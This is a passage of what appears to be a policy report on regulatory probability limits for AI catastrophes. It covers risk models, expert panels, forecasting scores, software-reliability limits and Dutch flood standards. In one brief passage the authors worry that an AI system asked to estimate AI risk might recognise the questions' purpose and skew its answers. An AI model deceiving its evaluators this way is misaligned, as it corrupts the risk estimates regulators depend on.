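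Suppose the limit on a catastrophic attack is 1 in 10,000 a year. Analysts think there is a 20% chance that a new model can guide a novice through such an attack. If it can, they put the annual risk at 3 in 10,000, and if it can't, at 0.3 in 10,000. The overall risk is

0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.84 in 10,000

which is under the limit. Testers then get a novice through a simulated attack. Such a test would succeed 80% of the time with a model that has the skill and 10% of the time with one that doesn't, so the probability that the model has it rises from 20% to 67%:

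(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.67

The risk is now 2.1 in 10,000, about twice the limit, so the regulator can act without waiting for an attack. Murray and colleagues also represent their scenarios as Bayesian networks, but each network follows one attack from benchmark scores to losses in dollars. The newer proposal would put attackers, safeguards and defenses into a wider network and track how close the resulting risk is to the threshold.

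Bayesian networks can require people to supply many probabilities. If a true-or-false factor depends on ten others of the same kind, the network needs 1,024 probabilities for that factor alone. Standard Bayesian networks also can't contain loops, though real attackers and defenders respond to each other.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to estimate the chance of an accident. They can usually list the ways a reactor or rocket might fail. Since nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI system, assessors start instead from the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace how each of these features might lead to harm, then work backward from the harms to the features that would make them possible.

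A simple version of their formula multiplies three probabilities: that the capability exists, that somebody misuses it if it does, and that the misuse causes harm. If these were 50%, 2% and 1%, the result would be 1 in 10,000. Assessors can instead place the likelihood in a broad band, which can span a factor of ten or more, and combine it with a level of severity. When the evidence is thin, a band is less misleading than a precise figure. But if the regulator's limit falls inside the band, assessors can't tell whether the system complies.

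### What the people who build these models doubt

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and governance. Its 11 authors include people who worked on the ransomware estimates, the Bayesian network proposal and the adapted nuclear method. They want risk modeling to succeed, which makes their list of its problems more convincing, but the overlap in authorship also means that much of this literature comes from one small circle.

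The most basic problem with models of catastrophic AI risk is that nobody can check them against outcomes. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but there are no records of AI catastrophes, and records of near misses are poor. Analysts can instead check whether small changes in the inputs change the result a lot. They can also test parts of a model in experiments, for instance by measuring how much an AI helps novice hackers. A model that passes these tests is more credible, but its final probability could still be wrong.

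Correlation between the steps also causes trouble. Most current models treat the steps as independent, Jackson and colleagues write, although an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. The effect can be very large. Take an attack with four steps, each with a 10% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds 1 time in 10,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI is strong, in which case each step works 82% of the time, and a 90% chance that it is weak, in which case each step works 2% of the time. Each step still has an average chance of 10%, but the chance that all four work is

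0.1 × 0.82⁴ + 0.9 × 0.02⁴ ≈ 4.5%

or about 450 times as much. Murray and colleagues avoid part of this error, because they ask experts to judge each step for an AI of a given ability and on the assumption that the previous step worked. To account for every link between steps, though, analysts need many more numbers. Five factors have ten possible pairwise links, and ten factors have 45.

Coverage of possible scenarios matters most for enforcement. Nobody can model every way AI might cause a catastrophe, so analysts leave some scenarios out. The workshop participants thought that many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound is enough for deciding which safeguards to build first, since blocking the most dangerous known route is useful whatever the unknown routes are. But a regulator enforcing a limit needs an upper bound. If the modeled scenarios add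 up to 0.4 in 10,000, a developer can claim to be well below a limit of 1 in 10,000, but the total risk would exceed that limit if the omitted scenarios add another 2 in 10,000.

Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models and comparing them, as climate scientists do. Two models might disagree about the total damage and still agree that one safeguard works better than another. That agreement would reassure a company choosing between safeguards, but it would not help a regulator who only needs to know whether the total is above the limit.

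They are also uneasy about using AI systems in place of human experts, even though people who understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons are rare and expensive. AI systems would then be estimating how dangerous AI systems are, and a more capable one might recognize the purpose of the questions and skew its answers. Even if it didn't, a parliament might not accept an estimate from an AI system.

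### Asking for the whole probability

The other approach skips the steps and asks people for the probability of the final outcome. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did this in 2022 with specialists and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert said 3%, with the middle half ranging from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they predate ChatGPT, but later estimates still differ widely. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a group concerned about AI put the risk by 2100 at 25% and a group of skeptics put it at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference.

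A catastrophe target would probably use annual probabilities, so the table spreads each estimate evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. This is unrealistic but makes the comparison possible.

| Estimate | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Average risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.1% | 0.13 in 10,000 |
| AI experts, lower quartile | 0.25% | 0.3 in 10,000 |
| Superforecasters, median | 0.38% | 0.5 in 10,000 |
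| AI experts, median | 3% | 4 in 10,000 |
| AI experts, upper quartile | 12% | 16 in 10,000 |
| Concerned group | 25% | 37 in 10,000 |

If the limit were 1 in 10,000 a year, the median superforecaster's estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI would be below it, and the median AI expert's would be four times the limit. A regulatory target would also cover disasters that kill far fewer people, so both groups' estimates of the risk it covers would have to be higher.

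### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks some of this disagreement arises because a single probability combines two kinds of uncertainty: randomness, like the roll of a die, and ignorance, like not knowing what is on the die's faces. He argues that most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophes is ignorance.

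Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Based on those three sides alone, you might estimate the probability of rolling a star as 1/3. Out of all six sides, you know of one star, so the evidence for a star is worth 1/6, which Lohn calls belief. Two sides can't produce a star, so the probability is at most 4/6, which he calls plausibility. The gap between the two, 3/6, is ignorance. If you turned over the other three sides, the gap would close, and belief, plausibility and probability would be equal.

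Lohn writes such a judgement as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. He calculates the probability from the first two alone, by dividing the certainty that the event will happen by the sum of the two certainties. Two very different experts can then both put the probability of catastrophe at 25%:

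| Certain of catastrophe | Certain of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

An expert with no ignorance has studied the question thoroughly and thinks a catastrophe is unlikely. An expert with an ignorance of 0.996 knows almost nothing about it and bases the 25% on very little evidence. A minister would want to know which expert gave the estimate. Similarly, the skeptics and the concerned group could have identical evidence for a catastrophe and still give probabilities that differ by a factor of 250, because they disagree about how strong the case against one is and how much is unknown. Lohn does not claim this happened, since nobody asked either group the necessary questions.

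The 25% given by the nearly ignorant expert also depends on the convention used to calculate it. If that expert divided the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, the probability would be about 50%. This supports Lohn's view that a probability based on so little evidence gives a minister very little information.

Combining several experts' estimates raises the same difficulty. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If each is ignorant about the rest, their combined belief is 32% and their plausibility is 100%. If each is instead certain that there will be no catastrophe in the remaining cases, the two conflict in 29% of the combined assessment. One standard method, Yager's rule, counts this conflict as ignorance and gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Another, Dempster's rule, discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which makes belief and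 plausibility both 4.2%. Lohn admits that such different results from different rules are an important shortcoming. His aim is to communicate uncertainty better, and he doesn't claim that the new numbers are more accurate than probabilities.

His distinction between belief and plausibility matters for a catastrophe target because it determines who has to prove what. If a law required belief in a catastrophe to stay below 1 in 10,000, a developer that had never studied its model's dangers would pass, because it would have no evidence of any. If the law limited plausibility instead, the developer would need enough evidence to support a belief of at least 0.9999 that no catastrophe will happen, and no AI developer could supply that for a new model. A limit on probability would fall somewhere between these, depending on how the experts handle what they don't know.

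### Which estimate has to be under the limit

Most legislators would set a limit on probability anyway, because people understand the word. They would still have to decide what to do when estimates differ a hundredfold, for example if the limit is 1 in 10,000 and five experts estimate the annual risk of a catastrophe at 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 2 and 10 in 10,000.

| Rule for combining the estimates | Result | Cut in risk needed to comply |
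|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.6 in 10,000 | none |
| Mean | 2.6 in 10,000 | 62% |
| Highest estimate | 10 in 10,000 | 90% |

For the same AI systems, developers can carry on as they are under the median rule but must remove nine-tenths of the risk under the highest-estimate rule.

There is a good theoretical case for using the mean. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the probability of a catastrophe is the average of the five estimates, just as the chance of drawing a red ball from a randomly chosen urn is the average share of red balls across the urns. Murray and colleagues in effect do this when their simulation gives each expert the same chance of selection. But the largest estimate dominates the mean. In the example, one expert accounts for 10 of the 13 points in the sum. People also have little practice in telling a probability of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000. If an expert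 wrote 0.1% to mean "very small", developers would face large costs because of a number that was not meant literally.

One extreme estimate doesn't skew the median, because the most worried of five experts could say 10 or 1,000 in 10,000 without changing it. But if two of the five have seen a real danger that the other three have missed, the median won't reflect it, and a limit on rare disasters exists largely to guard against dangers that most people don't expect.

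Using the highest estimate follows the workshop's advice that enforcement needs conservative assumptions. But adding experts can raise the highest estimate and never lower it, so consulting more of them can make AI appear more dangerous. A regulator could instead use a high percentile, such as the 90th, which is at least as high as nine in ten of the experts' estimates. It would then need a large panel, and the nuclear and cyber specialists might well decline, as 34 of the 43 people approached for the ransomware study did.

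Whoever picks the panel has as much influence as whoever picks the rule. If the most worried of the five experts leaves and is replaced by somebody who agrees with the least worried one, the mean falls from 2.6 to about 0.6 in 10,000, and the developers comply. Both panels would consist of qualified people giving honest answers, whereas a central bank could not change the reported inflation rate by hiring a different statistician unless someone falsified the data. Analysts would ordinarily give more weight to the experts with the best calibration, meaning the closest match between their stated probabilities and how often the events happen, but nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes.

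The elected politicians who choose the limit should therefore also choose the rule, since it determines whether the public or the developers bear the consequences of expert disagreement. A law would have to state both the limit and the rule, for instance as a mean estimate below 1 in 10,000 from a panel that an independent body appoints. Otherwise, an official could loosen the limit more than fourfold by switching this panel from the mean to the median, without changing the number that parliament voted for.

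## What years without a catastrophe can prove

No AI catastrophe has happened so far, and each year without one is some evidence that the risk is low. But simple arithmetic shows that this record can prove little. A regulator who used it to avoid depending on a panel of experts would face the same limits that engineers working on aircraft software ran into in the early 1990s.

### The rule of three

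Suppose an event has the same probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that it never happens is (1 − p)^n. If p is high and n is large, a record with no events would be very lucky. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would have given such a record less than a 5% chance. The highest value they can't reject satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

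p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death can claim, with 95% confidence, a death rate below 1%.

A system-year is one AI system in service for one year. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 per system-year, showing that the risk is below it takes about 30,000 system-years without a catastrophe. With 50 systems in service, that is 600 years. Even this is optimistic, because the 50 systems face the same criminals and rely on the same defenses, and developers often train them in similar ways, so the evidence from one system partly overlaps with the evidence from another.

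A worldwide limit is harder still to verify, because the world gets only one trial a year. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 for all systems together, each of the 50 systems has a share of 2 in a million. Confirming that share takes 1.5 million system-years, or 30,000 years with all 50 running. Adding systems doesn't help, because each one's share shrinks as fast as the evidence grows. Ten years without a catastrophe would rule out only annual risks above 26%, by the exact formula.

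None of this is evidence that AI is dangerous, since ten years without a catastrophe are just as compatible with an annual risk of one in a billion. But if the law required developers to prove from the record that their risk was below the limit, none of them could. If it required the regulator to prove from the record that their risk was above the limit, the regulator would have to wait for a catastrophe.

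### Starting from a belief

The rule of three ignores everything the regulator believed beforehand. Bayes's rule takes those beliefs into account. Suppose an official thinks that the annual risk is either 1% or 0.01% and considers the two equally likely. After ten quiet years, the probability that the risk is 1% is

(0.5 × 0.99^10) / (0.5 × 0.99^10 + 0.5 × 0.9999^10) = 0.904 / (0.904 + 0.999) ≈ 47.5%

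| What has happened | Probability that the annual risk is 1% |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| 10 quiet years | 47.5% |
| 100 quiet years | 27% |
| 300 quiet years | 4.8% |
| A catastrophe in the first year | 99% |

A decade without a catastrophe is weak evidence because it was likely either way, with a chance of 90% under the higher risk and 99.9% under the lower. A single catastrophe would be nearly conclusive evidence for the higher risk, which makes one 100 times as likely. Over the ten quiet years, the official's average estimate of the annual risk drops from 50.5 in 10,000 to 48 in 10,000, which is still 48 times a limit of 1 in 10,000. By comparison, the Bank of England would receive 120 monthly inflation figures over the same period.

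Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who study the reliability of software, asked what someone with no prior belief at all should conclude from a record without failures. For Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, the chance that a system which has run for a time T without failing will run for a further time t is

T / (T + t)

A system that has run for T hours without failure has an even chance of running for another T hours without failure. By the same rule, ten years without an AI catastrophe would imply a 50% chance of ten more, and a 1 in 11 chance of a catastrophe in the next year. Few people would accept that 1 in 11 estimate, but anyone who gives a much lower figure must be relying on something other than the record. Littlewood and Strigini showed that an engineer who needs to believe a program will typically run for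 a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand, essentially has to believe it before the test begins.

Some philosophers think a record without catastrophe is even weaker evidence if the catastrophe in question is human extinction. Nobody would be left to observe an extinction, so every observer finds a history without one, however high the risk was. Critics answer that survival is still evidence, because it is more likely when the risk is low. A prisoner who survives a firing squad has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss, even though he could never have observed the opposite outcome. This dispute matters little for a catastrophe target, because disasters that kill thousands leave plenty of witnesses, and ten years without one move the official's belief by only 2.5 percentage points even if they count in full.

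### New models weaken the record

These calculations assume that the risk is constant from year to year, but developers release new models to do things that the old ones couldn't. If 50 systems each run for three years without a catastrophe before better ones replace them, they build up 150 system-years. The rule of three then puts their risk below 2% per system-year, which is 200 times the limit, and the count starts again with the next generation.

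How much of the old record carries over depends on how similar the new model is. Littlewood and Strigini asked whether a company that had built an automatic landing system could count that experience toward software that flies the whole aircraft. They knew of no convincing measure of similarity between programs, so nobody could say. They also considered a development method that has produced n successful products out of n. Starting from ignorance, the chance that the next product succeeds is

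(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After 40 harmless models, the chance that the next one is harmless too would be 41/42, which leaves a 2.4% chance that it isn't.

Even a small change can make a program less reliable, because programmers who fix one fault may introduce another. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. They thought the only way to be confident in a fix was to run the program for a long time afterward. AI developers likewise adjust models that people are already using. A program's reliability also depends on how people use it, so a test in one setting doesn't predict failures in another. A model that has answered questions safely for a year could behave quite differently once companies let it operate their computers.

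Littlewood and Strigini recommended making each new design differ as little as possible from a trusted one and running it long enough to build a record. An AI regulator could ask for the same, which would make the record stronger evidence of safety. But developers compete by making large changes quickly, so they would have to give up much of what they are competing for.

### Software that must almost never fail

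Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two engineers at NASA, reached a similar conclusion from the time testing would take. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, such a system runs for ten billion hours before it fails. They calculated how long engineers running several copies at once would have to wait for a single failure.

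| Copies on test | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They added that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies of a system this expensive, and that a sound estimate requires more than one failure.

One shortcut engineers have tried is to test a program, fix each fault as it appears and project the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% after six fixes. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Later faults take longer to find because they cause failures less often.

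Another shortcut is to have three teams write the same program separately and let the three versions vote. If each version failed once in a million runs, and the failures were independent, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written and ran them on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Versions tend to fail together because some inputs are harder than others and different programmers make similar mistakes. It would take centuries of testing to rule out such joint failures. Butler and Finelli described a case in which engineers test for 100 years, see no joint failure and conclude that the versions are independent, although joint failures are about a thousand times as frequent as they think. Estimates that multiply the probabilities of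 the steps in an AI attack as if the steps were independent can underestimate the risk in the same way.

Computers are much faster than they were in 1993, so engineers can simulate far more running time. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledged this but found that their basic message still held, because the doubt is now about whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the results is right. AI developers can also test quickly. If a model answers a million test questions and none of the answers is dangerous, the rule of three puts the rate of dangerous answers below 3 in a million. But if customers then ask the model a billion questions a year, up to 3,000 answers could be dangerous. The bound also assumes that the test questions resemble the real ones, including those from people trying to defeat the safeguards.

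### How aviation manages with one in a billion

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) nonetheless requires that any failure likely to kill several people, usually by destroying the aircraft, be "extremely improbable". In the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), this means an average probability of about one in a billion per flight-hour or less.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours and guessed that a tenth of them resulted from the design of aircraft systems. They wanted Concorde's systems to do better than that, causing less than one severe accident per 10 million flight-hours. Checking every hazard against a combined total proved impractical, so they assumed an aircraft has at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and allowed each a hundredth of the total, or one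 in a billion. The figure is therefore a share of a total, like the shares of a world limit on AI risk.

Engineers can meet this standard for physical parts because they know how often the parts fail. If two separate units each fail once in 100,000 hours, and nothing causes them to fail together, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers have no such figures for the software. The industry's software standard, as Littlewood and Strigini quoted it in 1993, set no numerical requirement for errors because the available methods could not produce trustworthy numbers.

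Aviation has rules about design and how companies work. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Engineers must assume that the failure will happen and provide a backup that the same fault can't disable. When a system is too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts development assurance, in which the company checks systematically for errors in the requirements, design and finished product, with more checks where a failure would be worse. The FAA does not accept a calculated probability of one in a billion on its own if experience shows that the failure can occur.

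Littlewood and Strigini thought this inadequate because regulators were demanding a very low probability that nobody could demonstrate, then accepting something that fell short of it. In 2011 they repeated that there was little hard evidence on how well the recommended practices work. The FAA replies in effect that aircraft built under these rules have had acceptable safety in service, and it has kept the numbers from the Concorde program for that reason. This is a strong argument in aviation because airlines fly so many hours. Littlewood and Strigini cited a calculation that a system that just meets the standard has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years. Investigators can learn from such an accident, and the industry survives it.

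An AI regulator could not copy the flying hours, but it could copy the design rule without using probabilities. For example, it could require that no single failed safeguard be enough to let a model help someone build a weapon. When no one can demonstrate that a system meets a requirement, Littlewood and Strigini thought society could go without the system, accept limited confidence in it, or openly set a looser requirement for its early years. They regarded the last option as a social and political decision about acceptable risk.

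### The case against using the numbers at all

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on probabilities of human extinction from AI. They reason that, to be legitimate, a government that restricts people's freedom must give them a justification they could not reasonably reject. If it stops companies from publishing their models, for instance, it has to explain the risk to the people the ban hurts, so the forecaster has to be able to explain the probability.

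One way to justify a probability is to point to similar past cases, known as a reference class, as car insurers do. For human extinction from AI, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these is evidence of whether developers will build superhuman AI or lose control of it.

A theory can also provide the justification. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global famine, yet astronomers can estimate how often one might. They have learned from thousands of small impacts how frequency falls as size rises, and they use data from nuclear tests to help work out how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin harvests. AI risk depends on technical progress and on what governments do, and no comparable theory exists for either.

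That leaves forecasters with their own judgement, which differs by orders of magnitude from one forecaster to another. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that participants gave in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and found much the same speculation that ordinary people engage in, with no special evidence or models behind it.

Their argument is strongest for extinction. A catastrophe target would also cover an attack that kills 100 people or does a billion dollars of damage, and analysts could start from existing records of terrorism and cybercrime. Astronomers can extrapolate from small asteroids to large ones because both obey the same physics. Extrapolating from small attacks to large ones may be less reliable, because a mass-casualty attack may require different people, with different motives, from those who commit ordinary cybercrime.

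Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to think estimates of extinction risk are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They leave aside reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. That rule is defensible for a liberal state, but it doesn't show that the risk is low. To defend their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, Narayanan and Kapoor would need some estimate of that risk.

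### Scoring forecasters

A forecaster who can't explain a number might still earn trust with a good record. The usual test is calibration, which means that about 70% of the events a forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen. This test is weak for very small probabilities. If a forecaster gives a 1 in 10,000 chance to each of 1,000 independent events and none happens, the rule of three shows only, with 95% confidence, that their average probability was below about 3 in 1,000, which is 30 times the forecast.

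Scoring rules turn each forecast into a penalty. The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Under both rules, forecasters who have a definite probability in mind get the best expected score by stating it.

| Forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Logarithmic, no event | Logarithmic, event |
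|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 0.01% | 0.00000001 | 0.9998 | 0.0001 | 9.2 |

If the true chance of a catastrophe is 0.01%, a forecaster who says 1% will score only slightly worse than an accurate one when nothing happens, which is nearly always the case. If the catastrophe does happen, the forecaster who said 1% will score better.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare two imaginary forecasters who answer questions about different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The first always gives the true probability, and the second does too, except that they answer 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Each would have to answer about a hundred million questions for the first to have a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a forecaster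 who overstates small risks.

These figures depend heavily on the setup. Because the two forecasters answer different questions, luck in which events happen outweighs the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on the 99% of questions where they agree, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. About 1,000 of those would concern events less likely than 1%, so a tournament made up only of such events would need only about 1,000 questions. Catching a forecaster who never goes below 1 in 10,000 would take about 100,000 questions on events rarer than that. Overstating small risks is therefore hard to detect but not impossible.

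A tournament like that would have to use rare events that still happen often enough to score forecasts, such as company failures or earthquakes. Skill at predicting those may not carry over to AI, because no reference class connects them. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to an excellent election forecaster announcing that aliens will land within a year.

They also argue that the logarithmic score pushes estimates up, because a forecaster who gives zero to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty. Someone who thinks 0.01% and 1% are equally likely to be the right probability gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%. This distorts estimates less than they suggest, because a person with those beliefs should also act on the average.

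### Testing forecasters on smaller events

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give a number are still making a judgement. A minister who leaves AI unregulated because the risk is "negligible" has estimated that risk, but one listener may take the word to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in a million. Forecasters can also use numbers to track how opinions change. In mid-December 2021, users of the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at about a third. They raised it to 70% nearly two weeks before the invasion, while some commentators were still predicting that it would not happen.

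This is a good argument for using probabilities in public debate but a weaker one for putting them into law, where a developer might have to withdraw a product because the estimate is 1.2 in 10,000 instead of 0.8. Forecasts about Ukraine could also be checked against events within weeks, while forecasts of an AI catastrophe could not.

Forecasters could instead predict smaller events that might precede a catastrophe, since these happen sooner and more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worried forecaster gives a 30% chance that criminals using AI will black out a major city within two years, and a calmer one gives 2%. An official who at first trusts them equally would become 94% confident in the worried forecaster if the blackout happened and 42% confident if it didn't. If the forecasters gave those same probabilities for each of five unrelated events and none of them happened,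 confidence in the worried forecaster would drop to 16%. The official could learn far more from two years of such predictions than from ten years without a catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of this kind because forecasters can build up a relevant record, but they warn that the questions are hard to write. When they looked at a Metaculus question on whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040, the combined forecast from more than 1,300 forecasters was 96%. They agreed with the number but thought it meant little, because the question defined intelligence by performance on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

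Forecasts of smaller events also don't test the last step, from a serious event to a catastrophe. Suppose both forecasters give a serious AI-enabled attack on a power grid a 10% chance in any year. The worried one thinks 1 in 10 such attacks would grow into a catastrophe, and the calm one thinks 1 in 1,000. Their annual risks are then 1% and 0.01%, the two values the official was undecided between, yet they would score the same on forecasts of grid attacks. Only the outcomes of attacks could distinguish the two forecasters, and there would be about one attack every ten years. One that ended without a catastrophe would lower the official's confidence in the worried forecaster from 50% to 47.4%, about as much as ten quiet years did, unless investigators could also tell how close it had come to being one.

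## Probability limits for floods, reactors and spacecraft

Governments set limits on the probability of rare disasters long before anyone proposed doing so for AI. Dutch law gives each main dike a maximum yearly chance of failure, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has goals for reactor accidents, and NASA limits the chance that astronauts die on a trip to the space station. These probabilities are too small to confirm from a few years without a disaster, so officials rely on calculation. In all three fields, though, experience has shown that some of the calculations were wrong.

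### From a risk of drowning to a dike

More than half of the Netherlands is prone to flooding from the sea, large rivers or lakes. In 1953 a flood killed about 1,800 people and cost roughly a tenth of the country's GDP. A government committee then weighed the cost of higher dikes against the damage they would prevent. For Central Holland, the most populous region, it recommended dikes that could withstand a water level with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded each year. Dutch standards were based on water levels until 2017, when they began to specify the probability of a flood instead.

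Parliament chose the number at the base of the system. The House of Representatives passed the bill in 2016, and under it, according to Delta Programme's *New flood risk management standards bill passed by House of Representatives* (2016), nobody living behind a main flood defense should face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of dying in a flood. To turn this into a requirement for a dike, engineers work backward from deaths. In simplified form,

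yearly risk of death = P × (1 − E) × m

where P is the yearly probability of a flood, E is the share of people who get away in time, and m is the share of those left behind who die. Suppose 1% of the people caught by the water would die and nobody can leave beforehand. The flood probability then has to be at most 1 in 1,000. If half of them can leave, 1 in 500 is enough.

This is the minimum, but the standard is stricter where a flood would do great economic damage, kill many people at once, or knock out infrastructure that the whole country needs, according to the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Brief van de Minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2026). On the small island of Schiermonnikoog, the ministry expects a flood to cost tens of millions of euros. If a flood there cost €50 million, cutting its annual probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 would avoid an average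 of €450,000 of damage a year. In the river region, where a flood would cost billions, the same cut would avoid €90 million a year for every €10 billion of damage a flood would do. It therefore pays to build much stronger dikes in the river region, even if individual residents of both places were equally safe.

### Failing without a flood

The Netherlands has about 3,500 km of main flood defenses, divided into 237 stretches, each with its own limit. Most stretches also have a stricter signal value, so that the manager can start planning repairs before the dike reaches the limit. The managers (regional water boards and the national water agency, Rijkswaterstaat) must assess each stretch and report to the minister at least every 12 years. An inspectorate, the Inspectie Leefomgeving en Transport, checks that they have followed the rules. Its *Landelijk beeld van de staat van de primaire waterkeringen*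 (2023) covers the first round of assessments under the new law and describes the state of the defenses at the end of 2022.

| Category | Meaning | Share of stretches |
|---|---|---|
| A+ | well within the limit and the signal value | 3% |
| A | within both | 25% |
| B | within the limit, past the signal value | 10% |
| C | over the limit | 36% |
| D | far over the limit | 26% |

So 62% of the stretches failed, although none had flooded. In the terms of this report, that is a miss, because the law fixed the limit and the assessment rules beforehand. The miss has consequences, since all stretches must meet their limits by 2050 and managers have to keep weak dikes as safe as they can in the meantime. The 62% figure overstates how bad the dikes are, because one weak point fails a whole stretch. About 1,400 km, or 40% of the total length, need strengthening. The national program finished 230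 km in the ten years to January 2026, and would have to work about twice as fast to finish the rest by 2050.

A water board also has little reason to hide a bad result. If a dike needs strengthening, the board can get money from the national program, provided the inspectorate confirms that the assessment followed the rules. An AI company that reported a risk above the limit would have to delay a product.

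The inspectorate acknowledged that the software behind these grades could not yet produce exact flood probabilities, which is why the managers reported categories. Some of the underlying numbers were plainly wrong. Expertise Netwerk Waterveiligheid's *Analyse grote overstromingskansen LBO-1* (2024), a study for a Dutch network of flood experts, examined ten stretches with a calculated flood probability above 1 in 10 a year. For some stretches in the national assessment the figure was as high as 1, meaning a flood every year, although no main dike had broken for decades.

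Part of the explanation is that assessors started with cautious assumptions and refined them only until further work would not change the category. Category D begins at 30 times the limit. For a dike with a limit of 1 in 3,000, that is 1 in 100, so an assessor whose first calculation gave 1 in 10 had no reason to check whether the true figure was 1 in 50. The models also left out some things that protect people in practice, such as emergency repairs and the part of a dike that still stands after a slope has slid. Many of the ten stretches had passed the previous round of tests for the same types of failure.

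These overestimates were large enough for experience to reveal. A dike with a 1 in 10 chance of failing each year has only a 0.5% chance of surviving 50 years, whereas one with a 1 in 100 chance has a 60% chance, so the analysts set their cutoff at 1 in 10. They noted that other calculated probabilities could be too low, but left that question aside because it is far harder to establish. Fifty years without a failure can do little to show that an estimate is too low.

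The experts also disagreed about what the numbers were for. Some water managers saw them as a way to rank dikes for repair, for which rough categories are enough. Most members of the expert network wanted a realistic probability that insurers and emergency planners could use. A credible probability is one of the guiding principles of the second round, now under way. IPLO's handbook for this round, *Draaiboek LBO 2*, tells managers to put their understanding of a dike first and use models to support it.

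### Looser dikes under the same target

The government can change the legal limits as well as the dikes. The limits are now set by a government decree, which kept the values from the 2017 law, according to the official gazette, the Staatscourant (2022). In January 2026 the minister announced plans to loosen them for 11 stretches, eight of which are on the Wadden Islands off the north coast. On Schiermonnikoog the limit would go from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 a year, and most of a planned dike reinforcement would no longer be necessary. On one stretch of Terschelling it would go from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 100, which is 30 times as high.

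Three members of parliament objected, and the minister answered them in April (Bromet, De Hoop and colleagues, 2026, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*). He insisted that the level of protection had not changed, because the 1 in 100,000 limit on a person's risk of death still applied. The old dike standards assumed that no islander would reach dry ground outside the flooded area in time, but experts now estimate that 50–60% would. New flood simulations also showed smaller consequences than before.

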